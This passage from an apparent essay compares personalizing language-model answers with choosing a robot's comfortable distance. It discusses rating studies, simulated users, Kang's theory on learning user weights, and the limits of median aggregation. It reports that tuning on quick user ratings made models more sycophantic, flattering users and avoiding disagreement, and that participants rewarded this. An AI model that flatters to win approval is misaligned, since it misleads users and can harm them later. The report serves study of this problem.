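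Length explains much of the tuned models' advantage too. Each extra 100 characters in the first answer raised the odds by 57% that a participant would choose it. The version with personal settings still beat the ordinary model after allowing for length.

Tuning also made the models act more like a friend and become more sycophantic, flattering users and avoiding disagreement. Sycophancy rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings for both traits, and each extra point of sycophancy added 2.3 points to their rating. Sessions averaged less than an hour, so the study can't show whether less flattery would have been better for people over a year. But it does show how training on quick ratings can strengthen behaviour that may harm people later. Gârbacea's bounds would still leave room for flattery, because it is partly a matter of tone, which she would let models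 adapt freely.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users put the four versions in the right order overall. But when they read a participant's own conversations, they picked that person's favourite version only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about results based on simulated people, including those of Ding and colleagues.

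### When differences between users help

Disagreement between users can make it easier to learn what each of them wants. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes every answer by a list of features shared by all users and gives each user their own weights on those features. A learner has to find both the features and the weights from people's choices.

If every user is indifferent to some feature or combination of features, a learner can't find out anything about it from their choices. Kang proved that if users' weights differ in every direction that could change someone's best answer, the total reward a simple learner loses through mistakes stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, any learner in a broad class can face losses that keep growing, though only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

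Interpersonal distance meets the condition easily because it has only two features under the squared rule, d² and d, so two people with different ideal points are enough. With ten features, the simplest way to guarantee the condition is to have at least ten people, none of whose weights are a combination of the others'.

Kang tested the learner only in simulation, with ten users and ten features, and its mistakes became rare early in a run of 400,000 rounds. The theory assumes that each user's best answer beats the next best by a clear margin, which doesn't fit questions with several equally acceptable answers. Kang describes the evidence on personalization as mixed, because in some studies ordinary models match or beat personalized ones.

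### How far the comparison with distance goes

| Feature | Comfortable distance | A language model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can vary | One number | Length, tone, content, accuracy and much else |
| Who judges whether it is right | The person | The person on style, but not on facts |
| When a mistake shows | Usually within seconds | Sometimes after months, or never |
| Who is affected | Mostly the people present | Also third parties and public debate |
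| What the situation reveals about the person | Very little | Often a lot, through the question |

The case for the median depends on having a single dimension. Suppose three people rate answers from 0 to 10 on technical detail and on caveats. Ana wants neither (0, 0), Ben wants full detail without caveats (10, 0), and Chloe wants many caveats without detail (0, 10). Taking the median of each feature gives (0, 0), which is Ana's ideal. But Ben and Chloe would both prefer (4, 4), because it is closer to their ideals. Every alternative can be outvoted too, as in the vote on a robot's distance and speed. A reward model always produces a ranking, so the developer might never know that the group had no stable choice.

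The cautious default doesn't carry over well to a language model's answers either. Moving a robot back protects people from crowding and only slightly inconveniences those who want it nearer. Answers have no equivalent safe adjustment. Extra caveats can bury a warning, and leaving out a topic that most users find irrelevant can cause a low-income student to miss out on a grant.

A person's stated preference is also a weaker guide to what a language model should answer than to how far away someone should stand. Someone who says that 140 cm feels right is the best judge of that, but wanting to hear that a medicine is safe with alcohol doesn't make it safe. If the combination is dangerous, a developer can adapt how the model explains the danger to different people, but not whether the model mentions it.

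Some lessons from interpersonal distance still apply to language models. A good average can hide poor results for a minority, so developers should check results for each group, as auditors of a robot should. The poor ratings for demographic descriptions suggest that evidence from the person is more useful than a guess based on their background. People also prefer to be asked. PRISM-X participants gave an average of 74 out of 100 to methods that use their stated preferences or ratings, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history or psychological traits. Their behaviour was also a poor guide to what they liked, because signals such as which model they talked to first matched their stated favourite only 30 to 39% of the time.

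Stored preferences may stay accurate for longer when they concern a model's answers than when they concern distance. Two years after PRISM-X participants described how they wanted a model to behave, 92% agreed that the description still fitted them, although most had begun to use such models far more often. By contrast, the distances people found comfortable rose by half during the pandemic. But a general description is easier to agree with than a number of centimetres, and it doesn't specify what the person would want from a particular answer.

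The largest practical difference is how long a fair test takes. A robot's designer can learn within a minute whether a new distance suits someone. A developer who wants to know whether a personalized model serves people well would have to assign some users that model and others a pooled one for months, then compare what they know, how they decide and whether they still seek out people who disagree with them.
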